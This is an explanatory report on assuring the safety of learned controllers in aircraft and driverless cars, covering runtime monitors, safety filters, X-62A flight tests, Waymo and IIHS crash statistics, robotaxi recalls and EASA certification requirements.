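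These figures are good evidence that a monitor with a simple backup can save lives, but they don't give a success rate, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flight into terrain and states that 98% of these are preventable. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

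Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy problem to solve. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it in advance, and there is nearly always room to escape upwards. A pull-up lasts only a few seconds and usually has little downside for the pilot. A monitor for a driverless car has none of these advantages.

### Safety filters

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A *safety filter* instead changes the proposed command as little as possible, and engineers usually formulate this as an optimisation problem. If u_des is the command the learned controller proposes and b is a barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin, the filter solves

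minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to b(f(x_k, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(x_k)

and sends the resulting u to the machine. The filter thus enforces the barrier condition one command at a time.

Take the small plant from the earlier proof, x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k + w_k, with disturbances of up to 0.05 and a state that must stay between −1 and 1. Let the margin be b = 1 − |x|, and let γ = 0.5. At x = 0.8, the margin is 0.2. It must be at least 0.1 after the next step, so the next state can't exceed 0.9. Without a command, the state would move to 0.72, and a disturbance could add 0.05. That leaves room for a command of up to 0.13. If the learned controller proposes 0.1, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it proposes 0.5, the filter reduces the command to 0.13.

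A *predictive safety filter* doesn't need a barrier function that covers a large set of states. At each step, it looks for a whole sequence of T commands:

minimise ‖u_0 − u_des‖²

subject to x_0 = x_k and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)

with every x_i and u_i within the constraints, and x_T in S_f

Here S_f is a small set of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, it could be the states in which the car is stopped off the road. If the proposed command leaves a safe route to S_f, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that does. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only the first command of its plan and then plans again.

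Schoellig and colleagues compare the trade-offs of the two kinds of filter. A barrier filter enforces only one condition at each step, but finding a good b for a nonlinear plant is hard, and the result usually covers only some of the safe states. A predictive filter needs only a small S_f but has to solve a planning problem during every step, which can be difficult on a small on-board computer. An alternative that needs less computation is to simulate one fixed backup manoeuvre, as the braking monitor does, and let the proposed command through if the manoeuvre would still work afterwards.

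Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints, for instance after an unexpectedly strong gust. Engineers often let the filter break a constraint slightly, with a large penalty for doing so, so that the optimiser can always return a command. In some problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the filter breaks a constraint only when no command satisfies them all. The machine then keeps operating, but without a safety guarantee for that step.

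### Learning behind a filter

A filter can also protect a machine while the controller is still learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. At each step, the agent could push the cart left or right or do nothing, and during training it sometimes chose at random. The cart had to stay between positions −1 and 2.4. One version of the agent learned with a barrier filter between it and the cart, and the other without one.

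The filtered agent kept within the limits and reached high scores after fewer interactions than the unfiltered one, so safety and fast learning don't always conflict. A run ended whenever the cart went too far off the track, so the filter probably sped up learning by keeping the agent from spending much of its training on runs that failed early. But this was a single simulated example, and the filter had to predict how the cart would respond to a push. An agent that has always had a filter may also not have learned to avoid the limits by itself, so engineers would have to keep the filter after training.

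### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. They believe it was the first such filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. It avoids the optimisation and mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

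u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have left if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the filter starts to act. If λ is 0.5 at a margin of 100 feet, it is 0.25 at 200 feet and about 0.06 at 400 feet, so the pilot gradually loses authority as the aircraft approaches a limit. When no margin remains, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

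Over five flights in September 2024, the filter completed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the filter's commands stayed within the load limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The filter's model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. Engineers could allow for such errors by setting the filter's limits slightly inside the real ones. The tests show that the filter can handle hostile commands from a human pilot, but it has not yet been tested in flight against the mistakes of a learned agent.

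### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned agents have flown the same aircraft since December 2022. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been developing some of them in simulated dogfights for less than three years (*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from two programmes flew the aircraft on 12 flights that December. They fought simulated opponents in dogfights and at longer range while staying within real airspace boundaries.

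The agents had learned to choose tactical manoeuvres. Conventional "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s, backed them up. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that no test was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

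Engineers can add more layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies an aircraft as wingman to another. One monitor prevents collisions, the safety trips act as a second monitor, and a safety pilot watches both the aircraft and the automation.

In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programme made 21 test flights and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights. This is too little evidence to estimate how often an agent would need to be stopped, since even 21 flights without an intervention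 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one in seven flights. The agents also kept changing, because engineers retrained them daily (FLYING, *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*).

The frequent retraining is the best evidence of what runtime assurance can do. Updating a controller normally makes much of the earlier test evidence unusable. On the X-62A, the evidence for safe flight was about the trips and the safety pilots, which stayed the same, so the teams could change an agent and fly it again within hours. Simplex's inventors had this use in mind, and it makes a strong case for runtime assurance in testing. The flights don't show that an agent could fly safely without a trained pilot ready to take over.

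### Fighter flights in 2025 and 2026

The Have Remy project tested whether agents could learn to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then do so in a real aircraft. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly realistic simulators. At least five were then tested against simulated missiles in about six flights of the X-62A in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, started an agent from a tablet, and took over when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits.

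The agents mostly behaved as expected, and the participants concluded that the training method worked. In one case, though, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. A pilot would not normally fly such a manoeuvre. A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers have given it, so an agent may do something strange or unpleasant without triggering an intervention.

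*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A had not yet flown with real sensors to find its targets, in contested environments or against uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in 2026 an agent used live infrared data to track a T-38 jet and fly the X-62A into position behind or near it, making 27 intercepts in eight flights. These flights addressed the lack of real sensors, but an opponent who tries to deceive the sensor would be a harder test. In April 2026, the Air Force tried out improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

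Sweden has made similar flights with the Gripen E, a current combat aircraft. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew one three times, manoeuvring against another Gripen beyond visual range and signalling to the pilot when to fire. GovConExec reports that Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of more than 500,000 flight hours. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a safety pilot was on board, ready to take over. In November 2026, Saab, which makes the Gripen, announced that its own agent had also controlled the aircraft in such scenarios. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) describes training that involves millions of simulated flight hours.

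Most of these accounts come from the companies and air forces involved, which have good reason to publicise successes. They show that learned agents can fly real fighters through complicated manoeuvres, but they describe too few flights to establish that the agents are reliable.

An uncrewed aircraft can't carry a safety pilot, so it needs automatic protection. A prototype of the uncrewed YFQ-42 crashed in April 2026 because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The need for automatic protection applies whether or not any of that autopilot was learned.

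### When the monitor shares the controller's errors

A monitor can only act on what it can measure, so it can fail even if its software is perfect. If the braking car's sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 5 metres, the monitor acts 5 metres late even on a dry road, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 8 metres per second. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the monitor doesn't act at all.

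Perception is often the learned part of a car or aircraft. A monitor that relies on the same camera and neural network can check whether the planned path avoids the objects the network found, but it can't detect a pedestrian the network missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, a simple radar monitor might detect an obstacle that the camera lost in glare, though heavy spray could still affect both.

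Auto GCAS uses a map and GPS, so it doesn't need to recognise terrain from images. This makes it dependent on an accurate position and unable to avoid obstacles missing from the map.

### When there is no safe fallback

Braking to a stop, often the obvious backup for a car, can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the second then brakes just as hard, they will collide with a speed difference of 9 metres per second. The monitor's prediction would therefore have to include the car behind, and there may be no command that avoids both that car and the obstacle ahead.

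Engineers can respond by making the car drive more slowly and keep larger gaps, so that it always has an escape. This works for hazards the car can anticipate, but the car can't control how closely other people follow. A plan also counts as safe only under the monitor's assumptions about how other road users behave. Allowing for everything they could physically do might leave no safe way to drive.

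An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a backup controller has to keep flying it. The level turn in the Guardrails tests kept the aircraft away from altitude limits and airspace boundaries, but it could be the wrong manoeuvre if another aircraft were turning towards the same place. After an engine failure, the safest option may be to land, which takes minutes of controlled flight and often requires finding a suitable place. The backup then has to do much of what the main controller does, which makes it harder to keep the backup simple enough to prove safe.

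A professional pilot can serve as the backup on a test flight because he or she is watching for this problem. Even then, Gray said a safety trip can be "disconcerting", since the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble at first. The earlier driving experiments give little reason to expect an ordinary motorist to take over as well as a test pilot.

### When the monitor intervenes without need

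A cautious monitor will sometimes override a command that would have been safe. These needless overrides may only slow a robot down, but they can also hurt people. Suppose a learned driving controller would crash once in 100,000 hours. A monitor prevents every one of those crashes, but also brakes hard for no reason once every 100 hours. If one in 1,000 of those needless stops causes a collision, the monitor will cause as many crashes as it prevents.

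Filters and blended control help because they make smaller changes, and a system that can return control to the learned controller limits how long each mistaken fallback lasts. *Synergistic Simplex* also lets the learned and safety components exchange information about what they perceive, partly to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. This exchange needs careful design because an error in the learned component could otherwise stop the monitor from acting when it should.

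Engineers can also have the monitor wait for more evidence before it intervenes, but the delay uses up distance the car needs for braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's developers were worried about false alarms, so they built a one-second delay before hard braking into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. At 20 metres per second, a one-second delay uses up just over half of the 39 metres in the braking example.

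## What has driverless operation on public roads shown?

Robotaxis are the largest public trial so far of driverless vehicles that depend on learned components. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do on comparable streets. Their record is still too short to settle whether they also cause fewer deaths, and it doesn't show how safe the cars are at companies that don't publish their mileage.

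### What is learned, and what the crash figures cover

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, along with detailed maps that the company makes in advance. Neural networks recognise other road users, predict where they will go and help choose a path. Tesla has moved further towards an *end-to-end* design, in which one large network, trained mostly on recordings of human driving, turns camera images into driving decisions. The difference is a matter of degree, since Waymo also uses large networks that handle several tasks. Separate stages give engineers intermediate results to inspect, such as a list of detected pedestrians. An end-to-end network can use cues that engineers would not have thought to include in such a list, but it gives them fewer intermediate results to check when something goes wrong.

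Crash statistics can't show how good any of these networks is by itself, because they cover the whole service, including its maps, its maintenance, its limits on where the cars may go, and the remote staff a Waymo car can contact for information in an unusual situation. Waymo says this remote help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly attributable to the company happened when a front wheel came off in Austin. The same networks might have a worse crash record on unmapped roads or without remote help, and a better one with fewer mechanical failures.

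### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious or fatal injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

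| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from people | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Three serious crashes are consistent with a fleet average of 0.62 to 8.77 over this distance. At the lower average, there is a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and at the upper average, there is the same chance of three or fewer. Dividing both averages by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, which matters little statistically because the rate comes from billions of miles, but mistakes in constructing it could matter more.

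Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers the period to the end of March, implies the same three serious crashes, against about 50 expected. The fleet therefore seems to have had no serious crashes in roughly 50 million miles from April to June, when people would have had about eight, though late police reports could change that. The June figures, released in September, are the latest. The fleet was already driving more than 4 million miles a week before then, so by early December it had probably added at least 90 million miles that aren't yet in the comparison.

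The improvement over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would be expected to have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, and those 88 were nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. They had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

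### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate the expected number of human crashes, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them.

It then counts vehicles in crashes, because a collision between two cars involves two drivers. In 2022, for every million miles driven in the United States, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crash involvement with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it was.

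The next adjustment is for location. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. They average three crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. Waymo does this calculation for cells of about half a square mile. In data through July 2024, the weighting raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to Waymo (2025).

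The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. It applies this correction only to the any-injury figure, and it acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

These adjustments increase the improvement, but it remains without them. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. If the 29% weighting still applied, removing it too would lower the reduction to about 66%, but that would understate Waymo's improvement because its cars do drive in busier places. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which was peer reviewed, applied the method to data from 56.7 million miles.

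The count of serious injuries has a different weakness. Waymo requests a police report only if it classified the injury as serious or fatal in its own report to NHTSA, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if no police report arrives. The count could therefore miss an injury that Waymo called moderate but police considered incapacitating. Even if three such crashes were found, doubling the total, the reduction would still be about 90%.

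Some differences between the two groups remain. The mileage data don't include the time of day, and driving late at night is more dangerous. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. If impaired drivers raised the average crash rate by 45%, as in the earlier made-up example, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than unimpaired drivers. Newer cars alone can't explain the result either, because an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

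*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. This could also make its injury rate look better than that of human drivers, because an empty car has no one inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are similar, which supports that reply.

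### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed the many duplicates, as well as records of events on private property, crashes under manual control, and incidents such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. This left 736 crashes involving several companies.

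The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The Poisson interval for 64 crashes puts the reduction between 60% and 76%, but it doesn't account for any errors of judgement by the researchers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was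 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, so the sample was too small to conclude much.

The IIHS figure of 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% covers injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's result. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo's study adds missing crashes to the human count, while the IIHS study removes minor crashes from Waymo's count.

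The San Francisco results are harder to reconcile, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap probably comes from location, because IIHS compared Waymo's cars with all drivers in the wider urban area and didn't give extra weight to the dense districts where robotaxis operate most. The IIHS study also ended 18 months before Waymo's latest data, and the fleet's mileage grew more than fivefold in between.

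IIHS has no stake in Waymo's success, but the study isn't fully independent of the company. It relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily and on Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. Still, two teams that handled the hardest problem differently reached nearly the same figure for injuries, and their agreement is the strongest public evidence that any driverless service is safer than the drivers around it.

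### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. No company reported a fatal crash in the federal data that IIHS studied, which end in 2024, but at least one has occurred since. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died.

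At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet with that rate would have one death or none about 20% of the time, so a single death over this distance doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as the average driver. Even with no deaths, the distance would have been just short of the 275 million miles required by the failure-free formula used earlier. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways, country roads and much older cars.

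Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has long made this point. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he called the company's claims to be saving lives "hype" and calculated that, at 50,000 rides a week, it would need about 20 years, or 300 million miles, without a death to match the average driver. In September 2026, Waymo was completing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, and at 4 million miles a week, it covers 300 million miles in less than a year and a half. Koopman's timetable is out of date, but his doubt about the claim to be saving lives still stands, as does his warning that the calculation assumes no software update ever introduces a new defect.

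In its latest claim, made in September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided being hurt. That number is the estimated reduction in injury crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is a central estimate that depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 513, which is still a large benefit.

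Waymo cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as evidence about deaths. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid many fatal mistakes that people make, but human crashes can't include mistakes that only the software would make. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real traffic and includes the software's own mistakes. It suggests that deaths are probably lower too on the streets where Waymo operates. It would be a weaker guide to deaths if the fleet's rare crashes were unusually deadly, or if the cars moved to faster roads.

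### Stopping in the wrong place

Understanding AI also examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. Only one involved a moving Waymo that ran into someone and might have been to blame. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour but still hit a nine-year-old child near a school during drop-off time. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

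These accounts rely mainly on Waymo's own reports. A car hit from behind may also be partly at fault, since it may have braked for no good reason. If Waymo's cars often did that, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, but Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit 40% less often.

Most of the fleet's apparent mistakes came from excessive caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it over the next two minutes, but a fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Nothing hit the Waymo, and the company's published comparison counts only crashes in which another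 vehicle or person makes contact with a Waymo. A fleet's crash rate can therefore leave out some of the harm its cars help cause.

Crash data also leave out disruption that doesn't involve a collision. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports critics' complaints that the data omit blocked ambulances and intersections. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance could contribute to a death without appearing in any crash report.

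### Recalls and federal investigations

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall even if a software update can fix it. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern situations that are rare in ordinary driving but in which the correct behaviour is obvious to people.

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, because a child may be about to cross. After its robotaxis drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December that covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported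 no collisions, so none of these violations would affect its crash statistics. They are still dangerous, even though a car could pass many stopped buses before a child stepped out.

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* covers the defect. Between 16 and 29 June 2026, Waymo updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation to address it. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's robotaxis from freeways. The department said three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

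Within days, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet, though an earlier report gave 3,871. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. It was still working on a remedy for that problem.

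The 82% and 95% reductions cover only surface streets, so the freeway incidents don't contradict them. But a good record on surface streets is little evidence of safety on freeways. Waymo can send new software to every car within two weeks, but the school-bus case shows that it can take months to learn whether a fix has worked.

Waymo argues that regulators shouldn't wait for perfection, because delay leaves the driving to people, who crash more often. On current evidence, that is a good argument for keeping the service running on city streets but a poor one for letting its cars enter freeway construction zones before there is a fix, since the company can keep them out of those zones without giving up the benefit elsewhere.

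### Uber and Cruise

Two crashes each helped to end a company's self-driving programme. One was the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018. The car wasn't driverless, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was its human supervisor being distracted by a phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of test drivers. Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking during automated driving, so it couldn't act as a backup. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

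Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month in San Francisco, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The car then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant as a safe fallback, and injured her further by dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later told regulators that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to clear the lane.

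A Waymo car has since shown the opposite fault. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, and it ran over his foot. The car stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Staying still after a collision is usually right, and Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have become more cautious because of the Cruise crash. But always stopping or always pulling over will be wrong in some cases, so the software has to detect what is under the car.

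Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and California suspended its permits within weeks. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Nearly all public analysis of driverless safety depends on companies' own crash reports, and NHTSA can penalize an omission only after discovering it, so one misleading report can also weaken confidence in the others.

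### Tesla and other companies without public mileage

The federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS judged that 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's were serious enough for a person to report, but nobody outside those companies can turn such counts into crash rates. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions.

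China has large driverless fleets, but even less information about their safety is public. Apollo Go, the biggest, announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026. The government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, says that censors remove posts about problems. One failure was so widespread that it became public anyway. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a fault that affects many cars at once.

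Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. But Tesla redacts almost everything important from its crash reports, including the description of what happened, as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't judge who was at fault or whether a human driver would have reported the crash.

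Even a record with no injury crashes means little unless the mileage is known. A fleet that had injury crashes at the average human rate in Waymo's cities would have a 47% chance of reporting none over 200,000 miles, and about a one in 2,000 chance over 2 million miles.

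## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

Aircraft equipment needs approval before it enters service, whereas a robotaxi company can build up its safety record on public roads a few cars at a time. Aviation authorities therefore have to decide in advance what evidence about a learned component would be enough. EASA and the FAA both accept that existing software standards aren't enough to decide this. EASA is writing general requirements before applying them to products, while the FAA is starting with individual products and expects general standards to follow. Both have begun with systems that advise people rather than learned controllers that fly airliners by themselves.

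### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA set out its expectations in a series of concept papers, the first in 2021. The papers aren't binding, but since at least 2023 EASA has applied them to individual certification projects through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for a product with a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover.

The main idea is *learning assurance*, which is meant to catch mistakes in the data and the training, much as ordinary software assurance is meant to catch the mistakes people make when they turn requirements into code. It also calls for evidence that the trained model performs at a specified level, including on new data and under disturbances.

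Developers of conventional systems usually follow a V-shaped plan, working down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests of the parts and the whole. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped version for machine learning, which adds a second V. In the first V, the developers write requirements for the learned component, collect and prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. In the second, they convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, verify that version and integrate it. They then check the data and the learning again, independently, before testing the component and the whole system against their requirements.

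The two Vs help developers distinguish mistakes in the data or training from mistakes in the conversion. If a landing aid finds runways in the laboratory but misses them on the aircraft, the conversion may be at fault. If it misses the same runways in both places, the developers should look at the data and the training. EASA wants them to show that the conversion hasn't degraded the model's behaviour. If they later change the on-board computer, they have to work out which evidence still applies.

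### What an applicant must show

The data must suit the conditions in which the system will work. Developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, then check their data sets against those definitions. They must also record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to final training run.

Completeness alone requires a lot of data. The declared conditions for Daedalean's landing aid include six parameters. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a million combinations, so covering each combination once would take a million images. EASA also wants data to be *representative*, with conditions appearing about as often as they do in service. A set with one image per combination would be complete but unrepresentative, because rare combinations would count as much as common ones. Engineers would need to correct any error rate measured on that set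 before using the rate in a safety assessment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants also have to quantify how well the model generalises. A *generalisation bound* is a limit on the error rate on new data, and it holds with a stated probability. For a frozen model and n independent test examples, a standard bound is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012, so the true rate could be 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. A test with no errors gives a tighter limit. By the failure-free formula, 10,000 correct answers show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.03%.

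Developers can also derive a bound from the training data, but it has to allow for the many different models that training could have produced. For a model stored in N bits, one such bound adds N·ln 2 to the logarithm in the formula. A small network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has N = 80,000. Even with a million independent training examples, the margin is 17 percentage points, which is useless for safety. In practice, the evidence has to come mostly from separate test data. All these limits also assume that the examples are independent, so they don't apply to a thousand images from one approach to one runway.

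*Robustness* covers noise, small changes to the input, and unusual or adverse conditions. EASA is considering formal verification and runtime monitors as ways to show it. The agency also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA says the project aims to find concrete ways for applicants to meet the learning assurance requirements, so the requirements came before settled methods of meeting them.

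The last group of requirements concerns explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model behaves. A pilot needs much less detail, but needs it in time to use it. Developers of an image network might use a heat map to mark the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. This can reveal that a network identifies runways by the car park next to them, but a sensible heat map for one image doesn't show that the network will use the right cues in the next. When developers can't fully explain a model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

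### EASA's limits and its proposed rules

EASA will initially accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B, and a developer can't avoid this limit by arguing that the network is just one part of a larger system. At other levels, EASA will initially accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer.

These limits exclude most of the tasks that a learned flight controller might perform. Losing control of an aircraft is catastrophic, so software that can cause it is normally level A. Even Daedalean's landing aid, used only as a display, can contribute to hazardous failures, which normally call for level B. The aid would need independent protection to justify a lower level for its network. The ban on other kinds of training also rules out the reinforcement learning agents that have flown fighters.

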